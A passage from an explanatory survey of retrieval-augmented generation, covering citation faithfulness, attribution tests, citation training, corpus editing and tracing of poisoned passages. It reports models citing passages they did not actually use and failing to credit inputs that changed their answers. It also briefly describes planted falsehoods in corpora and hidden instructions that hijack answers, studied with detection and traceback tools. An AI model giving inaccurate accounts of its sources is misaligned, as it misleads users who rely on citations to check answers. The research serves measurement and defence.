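None of the agents improved reliably on Qwen. The only difference large enough to rule out chance was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 points worse. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding right answers does not teach a model to cite faithfully, and they propose adding a penalty during training whenever a citation follows the added words.

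This is good evidence against a large improvement, but not against a small one. By its own estimate, the study could reliably detect a change of about seven points, which is roughly half of Qwen's rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID. Every model also received the same five passages, so the agents couldn't search. This made the comparison fair but put the agents in an unfamiliar situation, and Search-R1 declined to answer about half of the QAMPARI questions. The test would have missed a difference that appears only when agents choose their own sources. Since the agents differ from Qwen in their training data as well as in the method, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

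Khan and Bhuyan summarise their rates as about one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions. This fits two of those datasets, but Qwen's rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. Like the 57%, these rates come from tests in which an experimenter had added misleading words. They show how easily such words can change a citation, but not how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

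The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. In the Joker example, Qwen's answer about Ledger may have come from its training, or it may have come from the passage about him, with the wrong source then cited. Only the first would be post-rationalisation in the strict sense. The second citation is unfaithful in both cases, because Qwen had already given the same answer without the added words, so the television summary could not have produced it.

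A more innocent explanation is that, once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it applies. It is not very convincing for the Joker, since "Heath Ledger plays the" breaks off before naming a part. It could be more plausible where the four words contain a complete fact.

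These rates are not directly comparable with the result for Command R+. That model could give several citations at once, the altered passages were ones it had judged relevant, and Wallat and colleagues left out cases where the phrase did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan kept them. Khan and Bhuyan also found that the chosen phrase appears again in 60% to 74% of answers even when no words are added, so its reappearance is weak evidence of the effect of adding it.

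### Inside one model

Both of these tests change the input and compare the citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a model for the parts that determine whether it writes a citation at all. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another, much as causal tracing does.

The model received each question twice, once with a relevant document in the prompt, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. Its instructions were to cite the document if it had used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After the answer "Kampala", the model could open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop.

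The researchers measured how much higher the model scored the bracket than the full stop. They call this the logit difference (logits are the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities). When they copied a state from the run with the relevant document into the other run, they calculated

Score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is a logit difference. A score of 1 means that the copied state alone restored the model's full preference for citing, and 0 means that it had no effect.

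One important place was the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying the model's state there was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that by this point the model has marked the name as one that also appears in the document. This information then passes through many components in the middle layers. Disrupting just one of them could remove over 60% of the citing behaviour, but no component could produce a citation alone.

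If the model cited a document because it had used that document to find the answer, the model's state at the answer should strongly affect the citation. Van Dort and Heuss found that this state was not among the most decisive ones. They suggest that the model decides whether to cite by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

Strengthening the components they had identified partly supports this. Multiplying their outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. But on HotpotQA, where questions need evidence from several documents, doing this also raised the share of right answers from 55% to 64%, so the components seem to do more than control citations.

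The experiment covers one fairly small model and short questions, mostly with a single document. Van Dort and Heuss did not map the components that produce the answer, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. Their choice of documents may also have favoured their conclusion. The irrelevant document named a different subject from the question, so a matching name was a reliable sign of relevance. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would have been a harder test. Still, the result fits the crude relevance check that Farahani and Johansson found in Atlas. It could also help explain the Joker example, where adding a name moved the citation.

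### When support is enough

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model used the passage it cites. If a historian writes a date from memory and then cites a book that confirms it, readers can still use the footnote to check the date. Similarly, the passage that calls Berlin the capital of Germany confirms the answer whether or not the model needed it. Qian and colleagues defend citations because citations let users check an answer for themselves. Their system uses a classifier to test whether the passages support each sentence of a draft, and removes sentences that fail before the model writes the final version.

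A journalist checking a quotation, a student looking for a source for a claim, or a customer pointing a company to its own refund policy only needs the cited passage to support the answer. A test for support would also show that the Joker citation is faulty, because the television summary doesn't say who played the part in the film.

But the reader has to open the passage and be able to judge it. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely check AI Overviews against their sources. Wallat and colleagues write that legal and medical documents can be too complex for a simple check. A reader who only notices that a citation is there takes it as a sign that the answer is well founded, and cannot tell a faithful citation from one that the model added afterwards.

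A supporting passage also doesn't show that the model weighed the evidence fairly. Suppose two retrieved studies disagree about a treatment, and the model would have given one side's answer even without retrieval. If it answers from its weights and cites the study that agrees, the citation will pass any test of whether the study supports the answer. The reader learns that some evidence exists for the answer, but not that the other study had no effect on it. A doctor who wants to know whether the system used both studies needs to know what caused the answer.

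If an assistant gives customers an outdated refund period and cites an old policy page, the company needs to know whether the period came from that page or from the model's weights. Deleting the page will correct the answer only if the period came from the page. A publisher that wants payment when its articles shape an answer has a similar problem, because the model may cite an article it didn't need and omit one that shaped the answer.

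## Can a test tell which answers came from the passages?

A company that doubts its assistant's answer about refunds can delete the old policy page and ask again, but to check answers routinely it needs a test that a program can run on every claim. Researchers have tried five kinds of test, which can give different results for the same claim because they measure different things.

Suppose a user asks when the fictional Tarnwick Bridge opened. The system retrieves three passages. Passages 1 and 2 both give the year 1931, and passage 3 describes the bridge's length. Two models both answer "1931" and cite passage 1. The uninformed model did not see the date in training and has to get it from the passages, while the informed model memorised it during training.

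### Checking support

An entailment model, like the one Qian and colleagues used to check drafts, is a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. Given passage 1 and the claim, it might return a score of 0.98. It works with any system because it needs no access to the model that wrote the answer. But its input, and therefore its score, is the same whether the uninformed or the informed model wrote the answer.

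### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out measures how much less probable the answer *y* to question *x* becomes without passage *z*:

score(*z*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*, all passages) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, all passages except *z*)

Suppose the uninformed model gives "1931" a probability of 0.96 whenever at least one passage states it and 0.02 otherwise, and the informed model gives it 0.96 in every case:

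| Passages in the prompt | Uninformed model | Informed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 only | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Removing passage 1 doesn't change the uninformed model's answer, because the model can still read the date in passage 2. Its leave-one-out scores are all zero, like the informed model's, even though the uninformed model took its answer from the passages. Only removing passages 1 and 2 together distinguishes the two models.

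Such redundancy is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, which gives the model 15 candidate extracts per question, 52% of questions needed a fact that appeared in more than one extract. The researchers then tested four models on questions whose answer appeared in several places. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid the copy that the benchmark lists as the evidence, but not when they hid every copy. They had only 25 to 32 such questions per model, but the effect is large. Hiding every copy shows only that the answer depended on the fact, not which copy the model read.

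### Fitting a simple model to random removals

The method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced removes many pieces of text at once. It divides the retrieved text into sources, usually sentences, and works as follows:

1. In each trial, keep or drop every source at random, with equal probability.
2. Compute the probability *f* that the model would write the same answer from the remaining text.
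3. Convert *f* to log-odds, ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)], which can take any value, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1.
4. Find the weights *w* for which a simple sum best predicts the results of all the trials:

ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] ≈ *b* + Σ_j *w*_j *v*_j

Here *v*_j is 1 if source *j* was kept in the trial and 0 if it was dropped, and *b* is a constant. The weight *w*_j is the source's score. The fitting method, called LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This suits answers that depend on only a few sentences, and it allows fewer trials than there are sources. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

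With the uninformed model, the log-odds of "1931" are 3.2 if any passage states the date and −3.9 if none does, a difference of 7.1. Passage 1 makes that difference only in the half of trials that drop passage 2. Ignoring LASSO's adjustment, each of the two passages gets a weight of about 3.5, so ContextCite detects their effect, which leave-one-out missed. But if five passages stated the date, each would matter only when the other four were dropped, in one trial out of 16, and its weight would fall to 0.44. On average, only one trial in 32 would drop all five.

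ContextCite does very well when the influential text has no duplicate. In tests with an instruction hidden in the text to hijack the model's answer, it ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Another approach is to compute each passage's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which the passages could be added. According to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), this is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

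### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

REALM's retrieval utility was an early test of this kind. The newer versions compare the answer's probability with all the passages to its probability with none:

contrast = log *p*(*y* | *x*, all passages) − log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The contrast is ln(0.96 / 0.02) = 3.87 for the uninformed model and zero for the informed model. Redundancy doesn't affect the result. But a contrast of zero shows only that the informed model could have answered without the passages, and it may still have taken the date from passage 1.

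### Changing the fact

In the last test, the tester changes 1931 to another year, such as 1958, in passages 1 and 2 and asks the question again, as Longpre and colleagues did in their substitution study. The uninformed model will answer "1958". The informed model may give either year, and its answer shows whether it follows the passages or its memory when they disagree. The tester has to know which value to change and find every copy of it.

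The tests also differ in what they require and how much computing time they take. In the table, a "run" means processing an existing answer once to get its probabilities, which takes much less computing time than writing a new answer one token at a time.

| Test | What it needs | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment check | A separate entailment model | One run of that model per passage |
| Leave-one-out | The model's token probabilities | One run per passage, plus one |
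| ContextCite | The model's token probabilities | 32 to 256 runs |
| With-and-without contrast | The model's token probabilities | Two runs |
| Changing the fact | Control of the passages and a value to change | One newly written answer |

*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce the compute needed for leave-one-out, such as using a smaller model in place of the one under study. The scores match the original model's less closely as the substitute gets smaller.

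### How often six models answered from memory

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used substitution to label 2,663 claims as coming from memory or from the passages, then checked whether tests that need less computation could reproduce those labels.

The researchers gave each model 800 factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question, and asked for answers with citations. A program looked for a number, typically a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. It replaced that number throughout the passages and their titles, shifting years by 18 to 40, and the model answered again. The researchers counted the claim as coming from memory if the new answer repeated the original number, and from the passages if it gave the altered one. They discarded answers with neither number and questions that contained the original number.

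| Model | Claims labelled | From memory (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2 | 0.6–2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5 | 4.5–9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3 | 6.1–11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2 | 6.0–11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3 | 10.4–16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7 | 12.6–19.4 |

For example, when asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1037 and cited two passages, although the date in the altered passages was 1866. But it also wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, because that was the date in the passages. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters gave citations for between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages.

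The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, though the intervals for the three largest overlap. Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B, so training matters as well as size. The trend may not hold for the largest current models, since most of those that Jeripity Venkata tested nearly always followed a false sentence.

The rates also depend on how far the altered date is from the true one:

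| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

It is reasonable for a model to reject a passage that dates the iPhone to the 1800s, and the same model might have relied on the passage if the date had been plausible. The figures therefore measure resistance to a contradiction of a certain size, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. The smallest change to a passage comes closest to ordinary retrieval. The number of worked examples in the prompt also affected the rate, which for Qwen2.5-7B was 5.4% with none and 12.6% with four.

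In the first version of the experiment, the program mistakenly altered the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might say 2029 in its text, so a model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title rather than remembered it. Human checkers disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and 15 of those disagreements came from this error. Correcting the titles and dropping questions that contained the original number cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2% and for Llama from 22.3% to 15.7%. Other substitution studies may also have overestimated how often models answer from memory if they left the original answer visible.

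In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the altered value but also mentioned the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong. The experiment had not allowed for this response, which Llama gave five times and Qwen2.5-7B once. Abbas and colleagues count these claims as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. A user who reads such an objection learns, without any further test, that the passages and the model's memory disagree.

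### Which tests detected the answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues compared ten detection methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen claim from memory a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. For example, if two claims from memory score 0.9 and 0.4, and three from the passages score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the claim from memory scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

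| Method | Range over the six models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment check | 0.45–0.55 | 0.51 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.54–0.67 | 0.61 |
| Contrast over the sentence | 0.62–0.75 | 0.70 |
| Contrast at the disputed token | 0.70–0.88 | 0.79 |

ContextCite, run only on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 trials per claim, scored 0.51. Redundancy is a likely reason, since several of the five passages may state the same date.

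The entailment check did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. This is a good argument about ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain their result, because the check used the altered ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The result therefore reflects a weakness of the entailment model, which didn't detect that the dates differed. With unaltered passages, the number search would fail too, because the cited passage would contain the true date in both cases.

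The best method compared the model's entropy with and without the passages at the token for the disputed number in the date. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the model is already confident of the date without the passages, adding them changes the entropy little. Measuring over the whole sentence dilutes the signal with words that have nothing to do with the date.

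The average of 0.79 somewhat overstates how well the method works. The highest score, 0.88, came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had only six claims from memory. The lowest, 0.70, came from Llama, which answered from memory most often. The experimenters also knew which number to examine. When the method had to check every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

A more basic problem is that the contrast measures what the model knew, which may differ from what it used. For 220 of its claims, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages. When the passages contradicted that value, the model followed the passages in 191 of the 220 cases. The method's AUROC on these claims was only 0.65.

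### Why a score of 0.79 doesn't give usable flags

AUROC takes no account of how rare answers from memory are. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and 82 of them come from memory, which is Qwen2.5-7B's rate. A detector has to flag the claims above some suspicion score, and a stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms but misses more of the 82. If the scores of each group follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 0.79 gives these results:

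| False-alarm rate | Share of memory claims caught | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 72% | 59 | 257 | 19% |
| 10% | 44% | 36 | 92 | 28% |
| 5% | 31% | 25 | 46 | 35% |

Even with the strictest of these cut-offs, nearly two in three flags are wrong, and the detector misses 57 of the 82 claims from memory. The wrong flags outnumber the 25 correct ones because 918 claims came from the passages, and the detector flags a small percentage of them.

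Abbas and colleagues used their real scores to test whether flagging suspicious claims would increase the share of claims whose origin the system presents truthfully. A correct flag raises this share and a false one lowers it, so flagging helps only if more than half of the flags are correct. No cut-off achieved that for any of the six models. The highest proportion of correct flags was 45%, for Qwen2.5-14B, in a set where one claim in five came from memory.

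Flagging becomes more attractive if missing a claim from memory is worse than raising a false alarm. Let a missed claim cost *c* times as much as a false flag. A correct flag then saves *c* and a false one costs 1, so flagging pays if

precision × *c* > 1 − precision, or precision > 1 / (1 + *c*)

where precision is the share of flags that are correct. With *c* = 3, a quarter of the flags must be correct. At that ratio, flagging reduced the total cost by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and by 7% or less for the other five models, three of which gained nothing. The largest saving in any test was 46%, again for Qwen2.5-14B, with *c* = 5 and a flag on 35% of its claims. That might suit a reviewer who is willing to check a third of everything, but few readers would be.

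### Training models to cite what they used

Developers can also train a model to give better citations, rather than detect bad ones afterwards. Rewarding right answers isn't enough. Khan and Bhuyan found no reliable improvement in how faithfully search agents cited after such training. The reward has to depend on the citations themselves, and different rewards measure different things. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), for example, uses a reward that compares the documents a model cites with those already marked as supporting the answer, so a model can earn it without having used those documents.

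Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, based their reward on removal. It has two parts. One measures how far a statement's probability falls without the cited sentences, and the other how well it holds up with only those sentences. Added together, they simplify to

reward = log *p*(statement | cited text only) − log *p*(statement | everything else)

The system samples up to ten citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can also train the model to prefer such citations to its original ones. Together, the two steps raised the average citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 for an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to cite. ContextCite, using 256 trials per statement on a related model, scored 68.9.

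GPT-4o graded the citations on whether the cited text supports the statement, so the higher scores show better support. They don't show that the citations became more faithful, even though the reward estimates whether the cited text affected the statement.

The bridge example also shows what the reward can miss. If the uninformed model cites only passage 1, its reward is log 0.96 − log 0.96 = 0, because passage 2 is part of "everything else". Citing both passages gives a reward of 3.87. The informed model gets zero for every citation, so it can't learn anything from the reward. Abbas and colleagues tested versions of the two parts as detectors of answers from memory and found average AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.67.

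Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, describe CREDIT, a method that trains a model to end each answer with a line naming the supplied information the answer depends on, or "none". They remove a piece of information and ask the question four more times. If the original answer was the one this information points to, they label the information influential when the model repeats that answer at most once, and not influential when it repeats it at least three times. They then correct the last line to match the label and fine-tune the model on the result.

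Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often it credits information that influenced its answer, and how often it correctly leaves out information that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. When the information was a user's suggested answer, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. Eleven leading models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 credited only 10% of the suggestions that had changed its answer. GPT-5.5, the best of the eleven, credited 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

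The leading models were scored on suggestions, so their scores don't show how well they report their use of retrieved passages. Zhou and colleagues did test Qwen3-8B with passages written to argue for a wrong answer. Training raised its balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, mainly because the model stopped crediting passages that had made no difference. When two pieces of information in the prompt contradicted each other, the three main models reached only 0.75 to 0.79.

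CREDIT's labels come from removing one piece at a time, so duplicates would make them wrong too. If passages 1 and 2 both state that the bridge opened in 1931, removing either one leaves the uninformed model's answer unchanged. The labelling rule would then count neither passage as influential, and the correct last line would be "none", even though the model got the date from the passages.

Even with a single passage, "none" doesn't show whether editing the passage would change the answer, because the label comes from removal alone.

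## Does changing the corpus change what the model knows?

If a fact is stored only in the corpus, editing the corpus should change the system's answer. If the weights also store it, the old answer may survive the edit. Editing the corpus can therefore both correct a system and test where it stores a fact. RAG and REALM both ran such a test in 2020, replacing the whole of Wikipedia with a copy from another year without changing the weights.

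### New presidents for RAG

Lewis and colleagues compiled a list of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked RAG who held each post, with questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?", using first one year's index and then the other's:

| Index | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% | 26% |
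| December 2018 | 12% | 68% | 20% |

(The last column is what the published figures leave over.)

The weights were the same in both runs, so the change of index must have caused the difference. RAG had learned to answer questions with the 2018 index, so the older index is the better test of whether its answers came from the weights. With the older index, RAG named the 2018 leader for only about three of the 82 posts. Even those three answers may have come from the index, because Wikipedia already mentioned some future leaders. In December 2016, for example, it described Donald Trump as president-elect. Articles from 2018 also still mention former leaders, which could explain some of the 12%.

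Questions about office-holders make it easier for the corpus to determine the answer, though. BART's training text probably named several holders of the same post, so its weights are unlikely to hold one strong answer. An article about a post usually names the current holder prominently, and the swap replaced every article at once, so few passages were left to contradict the new name. Changing the answer to a question about the UK's currency would be harder, since nearly all text about it names the pound.

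The test also doesn't cover deletion, because both indexes contained an answer to nearly every question. RAG got about three in ten questions wrong even with the matching index, so updating the corpus does not guarantee a current answer.

### "Lawrence" and "Thatcher"

Guu and colleagues pretrained REALM with a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, then replaced it with one from 20 January 2020. They report two examples, and the answer changed in only one of them.

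The first example was the sentence "Jennifer ___ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver." Wikipedia gained a page about this company in 2019. With the old corpus, REALM could not supply the missing name. With the new one, its top prediction was "Lawrence", with a probability of 0.13, followed by "Brown" at 0.01. BERT, which does not retrieve documents, predicted "also". REALM had received no further training, so the link between the company and the actress must have come from the new page. The weights may still have helped, since "Lawrence" is a likely surname for a famous Jennifer.

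The second example called for the name of the United Kingdom's prime minister. REALM predicted "Thatcher" with both corpora, although Theresa May held the office in December 2018 and Boris Johnson in January 2020. Guu and colleagues explain that the reader still retains some facts, and suggest that Wikipedia's many mentions of Margaret Thatcher may be the reason.

That is plausible, but the retriever may instead have returned some of the same mentions, since both copies of Wikipedia contain many passages that call Thatcher prime minister. Comparing the prediction with the one REALM makes from the null document would help to separate the two explanations, but Guu and colleagues don't report this comparison for the sentence.

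Both examples are masked-word predictions, but the fine-tuned REALM can only copy its answers from retrieved passages. Deleting every passage that contains "Thatcher" would therefore prevent it from giving that answer. It would then copy something else, which might not be right.

### Correcting a fact is easier than deleting it

In the Tarnwick Bridge example, the uninformed model can get the opening date, 1931, only from the passages, while the informed model also has it stored in its parameters.

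| Edit | Uninformed model | Informed model |
|---|---|---|
| Change the date to 1958 in every passage | Answers 1958 | Answers 1958 or 1931 |
| Delete every passage that gives the date | Guesses or declines to answer | Answers 1931 |

Deleting a passage removes a fact only if there is no other copy of it in the weights or in another passage. Yuan and colleagues found that duplicates in other passages are common. Correcting a fact is easier, because a new passage can override the copy in the weights.

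In Abbas and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passages for 87% of the claims it could have made from memory. If the researchers had deleted the passages instead, the model could still have produced the old value for any of these claims. Telling it to answer only from the passages might help, but models don't follow such instructions reliably when a task requires reasoning.

Deleting a document from the corpus doesn't change the model's weights. This matters little for a company's refund period if the policy was never public, since the weights are unlikely to hold it. But if the old policy was on the web when the model's developers collected their training text, the weights may hold the old period, so the company should replace the old page with one that states the new period rather than only delete it. Replacement doesn't help a person who wants a private fact to disappear,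 because the model can still produce the fact whenever the replacement passage is missing from its prompt.

After an edit, the system also has to recompute the vector of each passage that changed. This takes one run of the passage encoder per passage, which is far less computation than retraining a model.

### Tracing a planted falsehood

Anyone who can write to the corpus can plant falsehoods in it, so the risk depends on who has write access. A company may control its own policy pages, but many systems search public wikis, shared folders or the open web. Even without an attacker, no outside source of knowledge is likely to be entirely factual, as Lewis and colleagues noted.

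Investigators can at least search a readable corpus for the source of a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces RAGForensics, a system that starts from the question that produced the wrong answer. It retrieves the passages most likely to be responsible and identifies those that led to the error. Checking the whole corpus would take too much computing time and flag many harmless passages. Because removing one planted passage may only let another take its place, RAGForensics repeats the search until no planted passage remains among the top results.

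*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a system that narrows the search further, tracing a wrong answer to one passage and then to a run of characters within it. The system considers only the passages the model received and needs no access to the model's weights or internal states. An exact location is useful when an attacker has changed one sentence of an otherwise accurate page, because an editor can correct that sentence and keep the rest.

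Both systems start with an answer that someone already knows is wrong, so they can't warn a user who believes it. And if the false answer came from the model's weights, there is no planted passage to find.

### Does retrieval during pretraining leave less in the weights?

One might expect REALM to memorise less than RAG, because only REALM used retrieval during pretraining. Ordinary training pushes up the right word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. If a retrieved passage raises *p* for "pound" from 0.05 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.05, leaving much less pressure on the weights to change. Longpre and colleagues found that readers memorised more when their training passages were worse, which fits this account.

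But REALM's reader can still hold facts in its own weights, for two reasons. It starts from BERT's weights, so it has learned some facts before retrieval begins; Guu and colleagues note that BERT can already name the pound as the UK's currency. REALM also deliberately hides names and dates, so its reader practises predicting these facts whether or not the retrieved passage helps.

Guu and colleagues did not measure whether REALM stored more or less knowledge in its weights than a model pretrained without retrieval, but later systems provide some evidence.

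*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's RETRO, which predicts the next word rather than a hidden one. RETRO divides its input into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar chunks in a database and retrieves them together with the 64 tokens that followed each one in the original document. Extra layers then use this text to predict the next chunk. A fixed BERT network produces the vectors for the search, so Borgeaud and colleagues could compute every match before training and never had to refresh an index. Like REALM, RETRO ignores matches from the document it is training on.

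RETRO's database held 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during testing. RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of varied text, with 25 times fewer parameters. For models of 150 million to 7 billion parameters, retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger.

Borgeaud and colleagues also tested RETRO with retrieval switched off, and it did only slightly worse than ordinary models. This suggests its weights had learned nearly as much as usual. However, the test measured how well the models predicted general web text, where most words don't depend on a particular fact, so RETRO could have stored noticeably fewer facts and still scored almost as well.

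Atlas uses retrieval in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Izacard and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn new tasks from a few examples without memorising a lot of information. Atlas, with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4 on Natural Questions using 64 training questions, almost three points above PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. With all the training questions and a Wikipedia index, it scored 64.0. RAG had scored 44.5 two years earlier.

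These scores show that a model with a corpus can do well with far fewer weights, but not that its weights hold fewer facts than those of another model the same size. Atlas was built on T5, which had already learned many facts, and Farahani and Johansson later based their experiments on questions that Atlas could answer without a passage.

### Leaving the facts out of training

A more direct way to keep facts out of the weights is to not train the model on them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, using a type of model that later work calls a limited memory language model.

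They first had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model on these examples to mark the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. Each fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for instance, the entity is Napoleon, the relation is his date of birth, and the value is 15 August 1769. The 54.6 million facts went into a database, and the training text gained a lookup command before each value. The model trains on this text with the error

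*L* = −Σ_t∉M log *p*(*x*_t | *x*_1:t−1)

where *x*_t is the token at position *t* and *M* is the set of positions that hold looked-up values. The sum skips those positions, so the model learns to write the command and to continue after the value, but gets no credit for predicting the value itself. REALM does the opposite, since names and dates are the only words it has to predict.

When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a lookup such as "Napoleon, date of birth". A program finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value, and the model continues writing.

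*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this more flexible. Its store contains short pieces of text copied from documents, each linked to its source, instead of facts in a fixed three-part form. To search the store, the model produces a special marker, and the program uses the model's internal vector at that point instead of a written query. The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, and one that adds educational web pages has 2.2 billion.

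Both teams compared their models with ordinary models trained on the same text, and then switched the store off. In the table, Zhao and colleagues' model has 382 million parameters. Feldman and colleagues' model has about 360 million and was trained on 90 billion tokens of web text. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes short factual statements, and the other tests are sets of questions.

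| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore (Zhao and colleagues) | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| T-REx (Zhao and colleagues) | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| TriviaQA (Feldman and colleagues) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (Feldman and colleagues) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA (Feldman and colleagues) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (Feldman and colleagues) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
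| FactScore (Feldman and colleagues) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Feldman and colleagues take the fall between the last two columns as proof that the facts have moved from the weights to the store. That fall shows that the model relies on the store. To find out whether its weights hold less than usual, the last column has to be compared with the first, and the result is then less clear-cut. Scores on TriviaQA fell by half and those on T-REx by about a quarter to a third, but the score on PopQA hardly changed. Feldman and colleagues' model even did better than the ordinary one on FactScore. (FactScore rewards accuracy rather than quantity, so a model can do well by writing vaguer biographies.)

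The last column may also understate what the weights hold. Feldman and colleagues switched the store off by blocking the marker that starts a search, which forced the model to write facts in a way it had never been trained to. O'Neill and colleagues showed that a model can fail every question about a fact and still retain a trace of it.

Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains in the weights, likely in part because the marking is imperfect. If a sentence mentions "the Corsican-born emperor" and the program doesn't mark "Corsican" as a fact, the model trains on that word as usual.

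Still, these models are the best evidence so far that the choice of training method can reduce what the weights store. They are also easier to inspect than REALM or RAG in one respect, because each lookup leaves a record of the text that the program inserted at that point in the answer. In Feldman and colleagues' version, this text leads back to a document. When their model got a PopQA question wrong, the search had usually returned the wrong entry, and the model rarely misused a correct one. A person can read Zhao and colleagues' queries but not the vectors that Feldman and colleagues use for their more flexible search.

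Researchers have so far tested the approach only in small models, and it isn't always the most accurate. On T-REx, ordinary retrieval of Wikipedia articles scored 75.8, while a lookup model with 355 million parameters scored 58.7. Feldman and colleagues found that the two methods can be combined.

### Forgetting by deleting an entry

If the weights never learned a fact, deleting its entry should remove it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The task is to forget 5% of the data and keep the rest. A statistical test compares the result with a model that never trained on the forgotten part. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no reliable difference between them.

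Deleting the database entries achieved this without lowering the model's other scores. NPO, a leading method that changes the weights instead, made the model worse at other things. Feldman and colleagues later got the same result with their own model.

TOFU is an easy case for deletion, however, because the authors it describes are fictional. No model could have learned about them in pretraining, and every fact about them is in a known place. A real person's date of birth may appear on hundreds of pages in different words, and some of those mentions may not have been marked. Finding no difference is also weaker evidence than showing that nothing is left.

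### How much to memorise and how much to look up

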